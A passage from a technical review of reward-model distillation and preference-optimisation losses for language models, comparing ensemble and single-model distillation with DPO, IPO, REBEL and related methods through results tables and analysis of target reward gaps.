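To explain the ensemble's results, Fisch and colleagues recorded which member the policy matched most closely on each training example. When the training set favoured short summaries, the closest member was often one that favoured long ones, and vice versa. The selection rule may cause this, because early in training it picks members with small score gaps. A member with the same bias as the training set will give large gaps on most of its pairs, while one with the opposite bias will often give smaller gaps because length and quality push its scores in opposite directions.

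If so, the ensemble counteracts whatever bias the data have, without detecting whether that bias is wrong. This helps when the oracle's scores go against the bias and hurts when they match it. That would fit the single reward model's better results when long summaries usually won.

The developer also has to know what to vary across the ensemble's members. Fisch and colleagues found no benefit from an ensemble of checkpoints taken at different stages of one reward model's training. Those checkpoints had all trained on the same biased pairs, so they probably shared the bias.

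### Helpful replies without an added bias

Fisch and colleagues also trained policies on Anthropic's helpfulness data without changing its balance. Gemini 1.0 Ultra judged the replies:

| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble distillation against the starting policy | 65.8% | 1.3% | 32.9% |
| Single-model distillation against the starting policy | 65.6% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
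| DPO against the starting policy | 64.2% | 1.0% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble distillation against DPO | 49.7% | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| Single-model distillation against DPO | 48.2% | 3.6% | 48.2% |

Distillation from one reward model tied exactly with DPO when the judge compared them directly. The ensemble's 2.8-point lead would be statistically significant only with at least about 4,700 comparisons, and Fisch and colleagues don't report how many they made. They call the gains modest but consistent, though the table is also compatible with no real difference.

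### What the oracle's labels imply for sparse data

These experiments are not clearly a test of distillation as a remedy for sparse labels. Whether they could be one depends partly on how the oracle labelled the pairs, and Fisch and colleagues say only that they relabelled the pairs with it.

Suppose the oracle scores one summary 0.2 above another, which corresponds to a preference probability of 0.55. If the label always goes to the higher-scoring summary, repeated labels would all agree, as in the simulations of Ono and colleagues, and DPO would be correct to treat the winner as certain. Distillation could still help by giving such pairs smaller targets, because summaries that the oracle scores almost equally are hard for a reward model to rank. But it would not be correcting noise from having only one label per pair.

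If the oracle instead drew each label at random from its preference probability, 45% of the labels on such pairs would favour the summary with the lower score. A reward model trained on many similar pairs could then estimate a probability closer to 0.55, and distillation would pass that estimate on to the policy. Distillation should help most with sparse labels in this situation.

Every pair in the experiments had one label, and only the length bias varied. The results show that distillation can make a policy more robust to a biased selection of pairs, but not whether distillation's advantage over DPO would shrink if each pair had more labels.

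### Related losses

Several groups developed similar methods at about the same time. *REBEL* (2024) uses the same regression on reward gaps for reinforcement learning. In each round, the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the policy fits the gaps between the scores. Because the training pairs come from the current policy, fewer of its responses go unscored. *REBEL* reports matching and sometimes beating more complicated algorithms, but leaves open whether a loss other than squared error would work better.

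*Don't Forget Your Reward Values* (2024) divides each reward gap by the standard deviation of the rewards for responses to the same prompt, which helps with uneven inflation. If two prompts each have two equally common responses, with gaps of 1 and 5, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 2.5, and both targets become 2. Even an enormous gap would give a target of 2. The drawback is that a prompt whose responses are all about equally good gets the same target.

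Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, describe many of these losses by the target they set for the policy's reward gap and the way they measure the distance to it:

| Method | Target gap | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Infinite | KL divergence between preference probabilities |
| DPO with label smoothing | The same finite value for every pair | KL divergence between preference probabilities |
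| IPO | The same finite value for every pair | Squared error |
| Distillation | The reward model's gap | Squared error |
| RPO-bwd | The reward model's gap | KL divergence between preference probabilities |

The choice of distance determines which pairs affect the loss most. If the target is 1 and the policy's gap is 0, the squared error is 1 and the KL divergence is 0.11. If the target is 10 and the policy's gap is 5, the squared error is 25, but the KL divergence is 0.006 because both gaps imply near certainty. Squared error therefore gives the most weight to the widest gaps, which are often the ones a reward model has inflated.

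Zhang, Zhou and Cai train on a mixture of the original win-loss labels and soft labels, which are a reward model's preference probabilities. If the reward model gives the winner a probability of 0.75, an equal mixture sets a target of 0.875, or a gap of 1.9. This target resembles a single round of iterative data smoothing. They report that the method beats other offline methods and, with 42% less training time, performs about as well as iterative DPO, which repeatedly generates and labels new responses. The method still depends on the reward model being calibrated, because a probability of 0.999 is almost the same target as a recorded win.

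*Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* adds guidance from a larger model to DPO in a way that leaves DPO's optimal policy unchanged. The guidance can therefore improve how training proceeds, but it cannot give separable labels a finite best fit.

### Later tests of distillation

Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested the squared-error loss under very favourable conditions. They replaced the raters with a 340-billion-parameter reward model as judge and trained the policies on its scores, so the targets contained no errors. The table shows how often the judge preferred each trained policy's responses to the starting policy's, on held-out prompts from the training source and on AlpacaEval, a separate benchmark.

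| Offline loss | 8B, held-out | 8B, AlpacaEval | 70B, held-out | 70B, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 70.5% | 71.6% | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| RPO-bwd | 69.1% | 72.8% | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Squared error | 63.3% | 62.8% | 72.1% | 73.7% |

Squared-error distillation did clearly worse than DPO at both sizes, even though DPO used only which response won. RPO-bwd used the same scores with a different distance and roughly matched DPO, so the squared error itself is probably the cause. Using four responses per prompt made no significant difference.

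The labels in this test were unusually clean. Each winner was the highest-scoring of several responses, and each loser was a random response to the same prompt. DPO therefore had little noise to overfit, which may explain why its infinite targets did no visible harm.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model on the preference data and ran reinforcement learning against it. The resulting 70-billion-parameter policies won only about 53% of comparisons on held-out prompts. The learned reward kept rising while the judge's reward fell. A separate reward model worked much worse here than DPO's implicit one, though this experiment used online training rather than distillation.

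*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with other methods on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The targets were differences between GPT-4 ratings in UltraFeedback, a public dataset. To work well, distillation needed a learning rate one-tenth of that used for most other methods. In all six tests, the best method that used both ratings and labels did better than the methods that used only one.

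One of their combined losses adds the DPO loss to the squared distillation loss. For a pair with rating gap Δ, the best implicit gap g satisfies

$$g=\Delta+V\sigma(-g),$$

where V is the assumed variance of the ratings. This is the Gaussian prior from the single-model remedies, now centred on the rating gap and not on zero. At the V of 0.01 that Viano and colleagues chose, a rating gap of 1 gives a best gap of 1.003, so the label hardly changes the target. The combined loss and plain distillation have almost the same best fit on a single pair, and much of the difference in their results may come from the learning rate and other training details.

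RDPO, the most consistent method in these tests, has no finite target. Like the margin loss for HelpSteer2-Preference, it subtracts a multiple of the rating gap inside DPO's logistic function, so the loss on a pair still falls as the policy's implicit reward gap widens. Viano and colleagues limit the implicit reward gaps in their proofs, and a penalty that encourages such a limit improved the results for two of the three models. A finite target is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good results.

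Their theory does favour scores when they are accurate. The error bound for DPO grows exponentially with the largest possible reward, while their bound for distillation grows only in proportion to it. The proof assumes that each rating gap equals the true gap plus independent, normally distributed noise. A reward model trained on the same sparse labels doesn't meet that assumption, because one misleading label can shift its scores for many similar responses in the same direction.

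*A Unified Perspective on Reward Distillation Through Ratio Matching* (Hasanaliyev, Saereesitthipitak and Sanda) reports that *REBEL*, used offline with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, reached twice DPO's reward margin on Anthropic's data. A wide margin isn't evidence of better responses, and with separable labels it may be a symptom of degeneration.

### Distilling an ensemble into one reward model

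An ensemble's main drawback is the compute needed to run every member. A developer could avoid this by training one reward model to reproduce the ensemble's combined scores, but published work does not seem to have tested the approach with an ensemble of models trained on the same task.

The closest example is *RM-OPD* (2026), which distils three specialist reward models, for mathematics, code and safety, into one. The single model writes judgements of about 74,000 preference pairs and learns from the probabilities that a specialist gives to its words. The preference labels train only the specialists. The method combines knowledge of different subjects but does not average out the errors of models that judge the same subject. *RM-Distiller* (2026) also replaces wins and losses with numbers, training a reward model on graded preference margins from a single, more capable language model.

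Distilling a same-task ensemble could give the new model better targets than the labels. Gleave and Irving found that their ensembles' combined probabilities were well calibrated, and a calibrated probability gives a finite reward gap. The developer would have to choose which combined score to distil. The mean discards the members' disagreement, while subtracting the standard deviation from the mean lowers the score where they disagree.

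Distillation may not preserve an ensemble score that penalises disagreement, however. Ensemble members disagree most about responses unlike the labelled ones. If the new model is trained only on familiar pairs, where the members mostly agree, it has no examples of the penalty and may score an unfamiliar response as confidently as any single model. The developer would need to include responses from later in policy training, when the members disagree more.

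Sharing most of the network between members is a more established way to reduce the computing resources an ensemble needs. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) does this with separate output heads, as Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues do. *RewardUQ* describes a version that places several small networks on top of a pretrained model and penalises the distance between each network's weights and their random starting values. The penalty is meant to keep the members different, but it also keeps their weights finite, so each member's scores are finite even when the labels are separable.
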